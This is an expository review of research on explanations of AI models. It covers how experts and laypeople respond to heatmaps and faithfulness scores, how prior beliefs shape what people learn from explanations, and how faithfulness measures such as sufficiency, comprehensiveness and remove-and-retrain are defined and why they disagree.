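Each task had four images. Participants classified an image themselves, then saw a heatmap and a faithfulness score for a model's answer. The score, from 0 to 1, represented how often the explanation matched the model's output on slightly changed versions of the input. Participants then said whether they would recommend the model, and the researchers converted their responses to a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

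The researchers used no real model. They drew the heatmaps by hand so that each clearly fell on the relevant part of the image or clearly missed it. They paired each kind of heatmap with both very low and very high scores, such as 0.05 and 0.95. They told participants that every image involved a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate.

The table shows how much trust rose when the heatmap fell on the relevant part, and how much it rose when the score was high instead of low.

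| Participants and task | Effect of a fitting heatmap, score high | Effect of a fitting heatmap, score low | Effect of a high score, heatmap fits | Effect of a high score, heatmap misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taught students, butterfly sex | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Untaught doctors, butterfly sex | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

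Among people who knew the task, trust was higher when the heatmap was fitting. Every one of these effects was statistically significant, including those in both groups on the monarch and viceroy task. One doctor wrote that the heatmaps mattered more "than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

It was reasonable for the doctors to reject a model when the score was high and the heatmap missed the relevant area, because a faithful heatmap in the wrong place is good evidence that the model is relying on the wrong thing. Their mistake was in how they treated heatmaps with a low score. These gave almost no information about the model, so their position should hardly have mattered, yet one that covered the relevant area still raised the doctors' trust by 1.11 points.

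Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. All four effects of the score among laypeople were positive, but only one was significant, the effect of 0.80 among untaught doctors judging butterflies. Neither effect was significant among students judging X-rays, the only task where the difference in expertise was natural. One student said they used the score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". That is a sensible fallback, but it may depend on being shown a score, and users of real explanations seldom are.

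The paper also gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, but the calculation it describes, 0.05 divided by 36 tests, comes to about 0.0014. Several results it marks as significant, including the one for laypeople, meet only the 0.0014 threshold. The small groups, artificial explanations and imaginary recommendations are further reasons for caution. The finding about experts is consistent across all three tasks, but no patient's care depended on their answers.

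### Bogus explanations and stated trust

Recommending a model on a questionnaire is also different from acting on its advice. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but have no connection to how the AI reached its answer.

In one experiment, 80 people judged whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, based on the lyrics and a short audio clip. Participants then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The AI was fake, and its predictions were right exactly half the time. For half the participants, each prediction came with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Some paragraphs praised the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI was trained only on the artist, country and lyrics.

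| | No explanation | Bogus explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who switched to the AI's answer at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Average share of disagreements in which they switched | 8% | 8% |
| Median stated trust (−2 to 2) | −0.55 | −0.22 |

People given bogus explanations reported more trust in the AI than people given none, yet fewer of them ever followed its advice. They were also more doubtful that it could pick the next Eurovision winner. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 of the 80 participants answered the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also made better choices before seeing any AI advice, so they may have had less reason to switch. The study is better evidence that stated trust and behaviour can differ than that bogus explanations cause the difference.

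Most of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody pointed out that the AI could not have known about the singer's delivery. One person noticed that the explanations contradicted one another. A reader who saw only one explanation could not have noticed this.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar gap. Participants looked at the explanations and valued them, but the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the AI's recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions.

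Explanations can change behaviour in other settings. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 283 people predicted which university students would drop out. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched 42.9% of the time. The explanations showed how important each piece of information was, using highlighting, a bar chart or text. For people with no experience of AI, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, although the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 22.

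The text explanations did little to help people without AI experience tell good advice from bad. They followed the AI in 76.7% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. People with AI experience were better at telling the difference, following it in 51.1% and 36.9% of those cases. A test that measured only whether explanations change people's minds would have made the text explanations look successful for both groups.

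Participants also spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. To check whether people were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% missed it. In all of those cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. People may therefore learn least about a model when it gives the answer they expected, even if it reached that answer for a bad reason.

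### Prior beliefs and the explanations people accept

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied why people prefer one explanation to another. Each of 698 participants read about an automated decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. They then explained their rankings in their own words.

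In 135 responses, people favoured or rejected explanations because of the factors mentioned in them. One participant wrote of the refused loan that "income matters". Another said that unemployment was the critical problem and that no other reason mattered. The bank and its model were fictional, so these participants had no evidence about what the model used. They judged the explanations by their beliefs about lending, as the loan officer does.

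People gave such reasons less often in the medical scenarios, possibly because they knew less about the subject, as Ahn and colleagues suggest. This fits the finding that experts follow the heatmap, since a person needs beliefs about a subject before an explanation can agree with them. Overall, though, general qualities such as being easy or clear were a more common reason than fit with prior beliefs, and three-quarters of participants mentioned them. The responses date from 2022 and record the reasons people gave for their preferences, which may not be the actual reasons.

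Beliefs also affect how people handle gaps in an explanation. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw words that a model had used to detect fake reviews. When they couldn't see why a word mattered, some ignored it and others invented reasons that had no basis in the model's behaviour. Descriptions of broader language patterns helped them compare the model's reasoning with their own, but they still selectively accepted the patterns that matched their rules of thumb.

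An explanation that conflicts with someone's beliefs may also lower their trust in the model. A participant in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) became less confident after seeing that smoking had no effect on the predicted risk. It is reasonable to doubt the model, because a disease model that ignores smoking may well be a bad one. If the participant had instead blamed the display, they would have dismissed a correct report of the model's behaviour and missed the problem.

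## Do explanations that fit prior beliefs stop people from learning?

Models find patterns that people have missed, and a reader who doubts every surprising explanation will never learn about them, though some doubt is reasonable when, for example, a disease model ignores smoking. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, imagine a loan officer whose system relies heavily on how applicants charge their smartphones. If charging habits do predict who repays, she could learn something from the explanation about both lending and the system, unless she dismisses it because no lender thinks that way.

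### What gets through

A reader can learn about the world from a model's explanation only if the explanation is faithful and the model is right. Suppose the explanations are faithful and she accepts only those that match what she already believes.

| The pattern the model relies on | She already believes it | She does not believe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | She accepts it and learns nothing new | She rejects a discovery |
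| False | She accepts it and the shared mistake survives | She rejects a mistake |

She keeps her original beliefs, perhaps more firmly, whatever the model's output shows. This protects her from the model's unfamiliar mistakes, which matters a lot if the model is poor. But readers miss more as models pick up more information that readers lack. A model trained on human decisions is also likely to share people's mistakes. If past loan officers were prejudiced against a district, a model trained on their decisions may reproduce that prejudice, and their successors may find its explanations sensible.

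Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, use sets to compare the knowledge encoded in a machine (M) with human knowledge (H). M ∩ H is the knowledge they share, and M − H is the knowledge found only in the machine. A reader who insists on familiar explanations gets only M ∩ H and misses the discoveries in M − H.

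A preference for explanations that fit prior beliefs can stop people from learning in two ways. Readers may discount surprising explanations, or developers may choose explanation methods whose output looks familiar, so that readers never see the surprising ones. Experiments have tested how readers respond, but the evidence about developers is indirect.

### Investors and property experts

In Bauer and colleagues' first experiment, 607 laypeople played an investment game for money. In each round, a player had 10 units and saw ten characteristics of a borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. The player could keep the units or lend them. A player who lent them got 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

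Players first made decisions about ten borrowers on their own. They then made 20 more decisions, each with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. One group also saw a feature attribution for each prediction, drawn as coloured bars. Finally, everyone decided again about the original ten borrowers without help. Players didn't learn the results until the end, so they couldn't improve by seeing who repaid.

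Predictions alone did not significantly change how players later weighed the characteristics, while explanations did so only for some of them. The model treated competitiveness as a strong sign against repayment and patience as a strong sign for it. Players already judged both traits this way, and the explanations increased the weight they later gave to competitiveness by 149% and to patience by 59%. Players had initially relied most on agreeableness, which had almost no effect on the model's predictions. They gave it 45% less weight while they could see the explanations, then returned to their original weighting once the explanations were gone.

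The explanations also made their decisions worse. Both groups started at about 60% correct. In the final stage, players who had seen only predictions got 62.7% right, and those who had also seen explanations got 56.5%. During the assisted stage, the explanations worsened mainly decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, players with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% of the time for players without them. The prediction already reflected competitiveness, but players seem to have counted it again because the bar confirmed their suspicion.

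Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs more directly in a second experiment, with 153 German property professionals. The professionals used sliders to show how much they thought three features raised or lowered an apartment's listing price per square metre: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. They then priced eight apartments either alone, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and an attribution in euros for each feature. Afterwards they stated their beliefs again without help.

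Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs by €299 on average, compared with about €166 in each of the other groups. An explanation counted as confirming if it pointed in the same direction as the expert's belief, for example if the expert believed that a balcony raises the price and the explanation also gave it a positive value. The table, calculated from the regression estimates, shows how much an expert's later belief rose for every extra €100 that the explanation assigned to a feature.

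| Confidence in the original belief | Explanation conflicts | Explanation confirms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All beliefs | €30 | €47 |
| Low confidence | €34 | €45 |
| High confidence | €15 | €45 |

Explanations that confirmed people's beliefs had about the same influence whether confidence in those beliefs was high or low, but conflicting explanations had only a third as much influence on high-confidence beliefs as on low-confidence ones. For low-confidence beliefs, the difference in influence between conflicting and confirming explanations was not statistically significant.

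Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. They argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule would not give an explanation less weight merely because it disagreed with her. But this assumes she knows how reliable the model is. If she isn't sure, she may reasonably doubt the model rather than her own belief, as with the model that ignored smoking, and learn less from it. Telling bias from good judgement would require knowing whether the experts' confident beliefs were correct.

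These experts discounted surprising explanations, but under either interpretation, conflicting explanations still changed their beliefs, including confident ones. The strict version of the argument, that people learn nothing from unfamiliar explanations, is therefore wrong about these experts.

What the experts learned also affected how they priced an apartment without AI at the end. The apartment was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne had added about €652 for a high share of Green voters and subtracted about €613 for a low one.

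| Average estimate for Chemnitz | Low Green share | High Green share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help earlier | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions earlier | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations earlier | €3,140 | €6,092 |

The effect was strongest among experts who had changed their beliefs about Green voters the most. The evidence is firmer for the low share than for the high share, where the differences are not significant at the usual threshold. Bauer and colleagues reasonably worry that people will apply a model's patterns in places where they don't hold. The experiment shows that beliefs carried over, but it doesn't show that this did harm, because the estimates for Chemnitz were not significantly less accurate in any group.

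### The case for starting from what readers believe

Explanations should still take readers' beliefs into account. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) argue that people are more likely to learn from explanations tailored to what they already know. Their position paper reports no experiment but draws on established research in psychology and education. On this view, selecting explanations to suit the reader is part of teaching. For example, a doctor can give a patient and a colleague different but true reasons for the same diagnosis.

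Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty follow a review by Tim Miller in treating explanation as a transfer of knowledge from one party to another. On this view, the information selected for an explanation has to connect with something the reader already knows, or she won't understand it, and include something she doesn't know, or no knowledge is transferred.

Miller's review also found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why P happened rather than Q, with Q being what they expected. Suppose the bank's model rejects a well-paid applicant because of his postcode. The loan officer expected an approval, so when she asks why, she means why the model didn't approve him. A useful answer would be that his income is high enough, but the model rejects applicants from his postcode. This starts with her belief about income and adds the fact she was missing.

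A developer selecting an explanation for a reader can therefore choose whichever of the model's actual reasons corrects or extends what the reader believes, or choose the explanation the reader will accept most readily. Agreement scores measure only acceptance, so an explanation that mentioned income alone would score higher than one that also mentioned the postcode, even if the model used both.

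Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty add that explanations which help people learn don't necessarily satisfy them. People tend to like simple explanations that take little effort, while learning often requires them to stop and think. Explanations can also hinder learning by drawing attention to a pattern that fits the examples at hand but has exceptions elsewhere.

### Explaining a likely mistake

Explanations don't reliably teach people, even when they contain useful facts. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) studied decisions about nutrition. It found that AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decision-making, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025). *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports that explanations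 in image classification considerably improved people's performance while they worked with the AI, but brought no notable benefit for long-term knowledge.

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that ordinary explanations fail partly because they justify the AI's answer without addressing what the person was thinking. They tested an alternative with 628 people, whose task was to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, inactive, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Pilates is the better answer for her, but many people would choose resistance training.

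To produce a contrastive explanation, the researchers first trained a simple model on laypeople's choices so it could predict the mistake people were likely to make. They then scored the AI's suggestion and the predicted mistake on each relevant factor and subtracted one set of scores from the other. To use invented numbers, pilates might score 2 for muscle, 4 for flexibility and 1 for being indoors, and resistance training might score 3, 1 and 1.

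Difference = (2 − 3, 4 − 1, 1 − 1) = (−1, 3, 0)

The explanation would then be that resistance training is better for muscle but pilates is much better for flexibility. It would leave out the indoor setting because the two don't differ on that. GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences. This kind of selection is useful because the reader's likely belief determines which reasons to mention, but the reasons themselves come from the scoring.

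Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The learning score is the share of correct answers in the last set, adjusted for performance in the first.

| Help with the 14 questions | Learning score |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.32 |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 0.43 |
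| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 0.47 |

The gap between 0.47 and 0.32 is about three-quarters of a question out of five. People also learned significantly more with the predicted mistake than with the ordinary explanation. It is less certain that the prediction itself made the difference, because the advantage over a random alternative was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even the random exercises were often sensible choices, which would make an advantage over them harder to detect.

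The comparison with no AI may also favor the groups with AI help, because the researchers excluded people who performed close to chance only from those groups. This exclusion doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of explanation in the same way. The tests also followed immediately, so nobody knows how long the learning lasted.

People who were more willing to consider opposing views learned more from the predicted contrast, scoring 0.52 compared with 0.42 for those less willing. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, so a satisfaction survey would not have identified the best explanations.

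The experiment also shows how people respond to an AI that shares their mistakes. The AI was simulated, with an accuracy of about 71%, and the researchers designed its errors to match the wrong answers that laypeople were most likely to give. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with its help answered 14% correctly, compared with 29% for people working alone. They followed the wrong suggestion 58% of the time, whether they saw ordinary explanations or the predicted contrast. This is direct evidence that people accept an AI's mistakes when the mistakes are common human ones. But the AI never made an unusual mistake, so the experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from a general willingness to follow the AI.

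### Incorrect explanations of correct advice

Prior beliefs can also protect people, because someone who knows a subject may notice that an explanation is wrong. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied people without that protection by asking 160 participants, most of whom would have known little about architectural styles, to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian.

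Participants classified six photographs alone, 12 with an AI's help, and then six more alone. The AI always named the correct style, but in one group its explanations described features of the wrong style, chosen so that participants would not spot the error by looking at the photograph. For example, the AI might correctly identify a building as Art Nouveau but give reasons that apply to Art Deco. While they had the AI's help, participants could open a correct description of the styles at any time. At the end, they described each style in their own words, and a language model marked the descriptions.

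| Help with the 12 photographs | Correct with help | Correct later, alone | Change from first test | Mark for descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

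While using the AI, people given incorrect explanations were right less often than people given correct ones. Both groups got the same advice, which was always correct, so the incorrect explanations must have led some people to reject it.

The evidence of lasting harm is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Spitzer and colleagues predicted that incorrect explanations would lower accuracy in the later test, but their data did not support this. The nine-point gap between people given correct explanations and people given incorrect ones was not statistically significant, and most of it existed before anyone received help, as the two groups' similar improvements show. People given incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people given advice alone, but not significantly worse than people given correct explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026)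 nevertheless summarises the architecture experiment as showing that incorrect explanations impaired people's later independent performance.

The same paper describes a bird identification experiment in which incorrect explanations reduced accuracy, particularly among non-experts. This fits the idea that knowledge offers some protection against being misled. It also complicates the case against familiar explanations, because people who check explanations against what they know can reject wrong ones as well as ones they could have learned from.

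### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

If people can't learn from unfamiliar explanations, it would matter little whether readers or developers filtered them out. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero to test whether people can learn unfamiliar ideas from an AI model. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. It had no human games to imitate, so it could develop ideas that human players had missed.

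The researchers searched for these ideas in AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers recorded the activations along the preferred continuation (z⁺) and along a worse one (z⁻), then looked for a list of numbers v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A suitable v therefore gives the preferred plan at least as high a score as the worse plan throughout. Many lists do this, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of its entries at zero. They called each such list a concept and could find other chess positions that illustrated it.

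Most of these concepts were useless or already known. The researchers tested whether each concept was useful by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if this training helped the weaker version with new positions of the same kind, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether each remaining concept was new by trying to reconstruct it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept the concepts that could be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

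Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
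| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster had chosen a natural move that developed a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. It could then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight. Without the weakness, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster called a move in another puzzle for this concept "not natural", but solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterwards.

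With only four players and no comparison group, the experiment is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is still more than twice the larger error, so chance alone is not a very likely explanation.

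The conditions were also unusually good for learning. Grandmasters know that the best chess programs are stronger than they are, so they have little reason to dismiss an odd move as a mistake. A loan officer doesn't know whether her bank's model is better than she is. The researchers taught entirely through examples, which avoided the problem of describing new ideas in existing words. They chose exceptionally strong players because they expected the concepts to be just beyond what such players already knew. This is consistent with the communication account, because the grandmasters' existing knowledge let them understand solutions whose content was new to them.

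A developer who judged these concepts by human agreement would probably have rejected them. Before the teaching, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero's solution on only a quarter of the puzzles, so its plans would have scored low against their moves. Schut and colleagues believe that most research on interpreting models is confined to M ∩ H, the knowledge that models and humans share, and many of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed supported new methods with anecdotal evidence alone. Both observations make it plausible that developers discard methods whose output seems strange.

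None of these experiments measured how much people fail to learn as a result. To find out, researchers could have one group of developers choose explanation methods by agreement and another choose by faithfulness, then compare what readers learn from each group's explanations. Ordinary user studies can't detect this loss, because participants see only the explanations that developers kept.

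## Can changing the input show whether an explanation is faithful?

In the refused loan example, raising the income on the form does not change the refusal, but changing the postcode reverses it. This is evidence against "low income" and for "postcode" as the explanation, whichever reason a loan officer would find more sensible.

Researchers apply the same idea to feature attributions and rationales on a larger scale. They erase the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and expect the model's output to change, or they erase everything else and expect it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this assumes some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently, an assumption they don't necessarily endorse. The assumption can easily fail. Suppose a model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and everyone with debts above a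 limit, and one applicant meets both conditions. Changing only the postcode or only the debts wouldn't reverse the refusal, so someone who changed one thing at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Three common measures quantify this idea by comparing the model's score for its original answer, such as the probability it gives to "refuse", before and after a change to the input.

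Infidelity, a measure Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats feature attributions as predictions of how far the model's score will fall when someone changes the input.

Infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

The predicted fall is φ · I, where φ is the list of attributions and I lists how much each feature changed. If the change only removes features, the predicted fall is the sum of their attributions. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means that every predicted fall was correct.

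The other two measures, from DeYoung and colleagues in 2020, apply to rationales.

Sufficiency = score on the full input − score on the rationale alone

Comprehensiveness = score on the full input − score with the rationale removed

A low sufficiency value is good because it means the rationale alone produces nearly the original score. A high comprehensiveness value is also good because it means the score drops when the rationale is removed.

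The two can disagree even on a tiny example. Suppose an input has three parts, A, B and C, and the model gives these scores:

| Parts the model sees | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.7 |
| A | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 |

One explanation selects A as the rationale and another selects C.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
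| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |

A is the better rationale by sufficiency and C is better by comprehensiveness, and both results are correct. A supports the answer well on its own, but B and C together support it even better, so removing A has little effect. C supports the answer only weakly on its own, but removing it reduces the support more than removing A does.

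An attribution has low infidelity if it predicts how much the score changes when the input changes. In the same example, removing A lowers the score by 0.1 and removing C lowers it by 0.2, so an attribution of 0.1 to A and 0.2 to C has an infidelity of 0 on those two changes. An attribution that gives each part the score it achieves alone, 0.7 for A and 0.4 for C, has an infidelity of (0.6² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 = 0.2, although its numbers also describe the model correctly.

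The length of a rationale also affects these scores. A rationale that contains the whole input is useless as an explanation, but it has a sufficiency of 0 because nothing is missing, and usually a high comprehensiveness because removing it removes everything. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues also average their measures over rationales made of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

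Researchers can also change an input slightly in a way that should not matter, confirm that the model's decision stays the same, and check whether the explanation does too. Jacovi and Goldberg describe such tests and consider them more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. For example, an explanation method that always answered "low income" would pass, however the model made its decisions.

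### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is an invented model that has four features and scores 20 on the full input. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale.

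| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one measure. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two measures. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially strange.

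To explain such reversals, Shanklin and colleagues break each test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. They rebuilt eight existing measures from these choices, and the rebuilt versions rank explanations exactly as the originals do. The table describes six of them.

| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
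| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | Features changed according to a chosen distribution | The attributions predict the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced, all the same size | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features disturbed with noise | The score moves in either direction | Average |
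| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale removed | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image in stages | The score rises early | Average |

Small differences in these choices can change how an explanation scores. Suppose an explanation highlights a word, and removing that word makes the model more confident in its answer. This lowers the explanation's comprehensiveness score because the model's confidence rose, but improves its prediction gap score because the confidence changed. Similarly, an attribution whose values are in the right proportions but ten times too large can have a perfect faithfulness correlation and a very poor infidelity score.

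Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the disagreement among the eight measures reflects choices that the word "faithful" leaves open. They reject the idea that researchers have rival views of what faithfulness is, because all eight measures judge an explanation by the model's outputs. They also reject the idea that the measures capture the same quantity with different errors, because the measures are defined to measure different things. They also argue that a rationale has no fixed meaning. A loan officer could take "income" to mean that the refusal depended on income, or that the income figure alone was enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests the first reading and sufficiency tests the second. On this view, people should choose the test that fits how they will use the explanation, as Shanklin and colleagues try to do for the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants.

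Other researchers blame the measures. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is a sensible goal for models that work on networks of linked data. The 2025 review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that four tests of image heatmaps ranked the same methods differently. It also describes an experiment by Poppi and colleagues in which a deliberately absurd heatmap, called Fake-CAM, scored better than leading methods on existing measures.

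The four-feature example settles part of this dispute. The measures disagree even though every number is exact, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a measure is unreliable. But the example can't show how much of the disagreement in practice arises for the same reason. Fake-CAM is hard to excuse as a matter of interpretation, because it is hard to think of a use for which an absurd heatmap is the best explanation. The finding that all eight measures share a standard is less informative than it looks, since Shanklin and colleagues' framework admits only measures that judge explanations by the model's outputs. They separate the question of whether a measure is reliable from the question of which claim to test. Someone evaluating an explanation has to answer both, and the best-known reliability problem comes from the altered inputs.

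### Deletion makes strange inputs

Removing "boring" from the film review "The movie was boring but visually ok" leaves "The movie was but visually ok". Sentences like this are rare in the ordinary reviews used to train a model. If the model's score falls, it may have relied on "boring", or it may handle broken sentences poorly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with an average colour. When they trained new networks of the same design from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, these got 63.5% right. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the information needed, so much of the original network's drop in accuracy probably came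 from the images being unfamiliar.

Altering a word partially might cause less confusion than deleting it. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for testing explanations of text classifiers, replaces the usual sufficiency and comprehensiveness with "soft" versions. These randomly blank out some of the numbers that represent a word inside the model, and the word's attribution determines how many. Dhaini and colleagues cite evidence that this measures faithfulness more accurately. In their own trial, on one model and one set of film reviews, DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness while SHAP did best on agreement with human rationales, so the two criteria would have led a developer to choose different explanation methods.

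Hooker and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works in four steps:

1. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. The researchers replace the top-ranked pixels with an average colour, at levels from 10% to 90%.
3. They train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five times at each level.
4. They measure how many altered test images the new networks classify correctly.

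If the method found the pixels that matter, removing them should lower accuracy faster than removing pixels at random. The new networks were trained on damaged images, so the damage no longer makes the test images unlike their training data.

Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show the advantage of retraining. Each example had 16 features, only four of them informative, and they tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so the ranking looked reasonably good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone, correctly indicating that they were useless.

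They then tested 18 methods on three large collections of photographs. The basic methods, including gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than random removal. Two methods that combine attributions from 15 slightly noisy copies of the image did far better, but a third that takes a plain average of such attributions did worse than a single attribution. Many people were presumably using convincing heatmaps that did no better in this test than random guesses.

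### What retraining gets wrong

Retraining means that the test uses a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a bank removes the postcode from every past application and trains a new model. If the applications also record the branch where each person applied, the new model can use the branch to infer the district. Its accuracy would barely fall, even though the original model relied on the postcode. Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained model is a different one, but argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. When accuracy doesn't fall, the features may have been unimportant, or other inputs may contain the same information.

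*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts the method to text and tries to deal with this redundancy recursively. It removes the words that look most important, retrains the model, and recalculates importance for the new model before removing more. Once the postcode was gone, the branch would rise in the ranking and be removed next. This helps to find all the copies of a piece of information, but after the first round the explanations are for retrained models rather than the original.

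A second, less obvious flaw is that the removed pixels leave a shape behind. If a method outlines every bird perfectly, ROAR replaces each bird with a bird-shaped patch of a single colour, and the new network can learn to recognise birds by their patches. Its accuracy then stays high, so the perfect method looks useless. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), Rong and colleagues named this problem "class information leakage" in 2022. Random removal leaves no such shape, so the test unfairly favours it. Leakage may therefore have contributed to the finding that common methods were no better than random, though those results don't show by how much.

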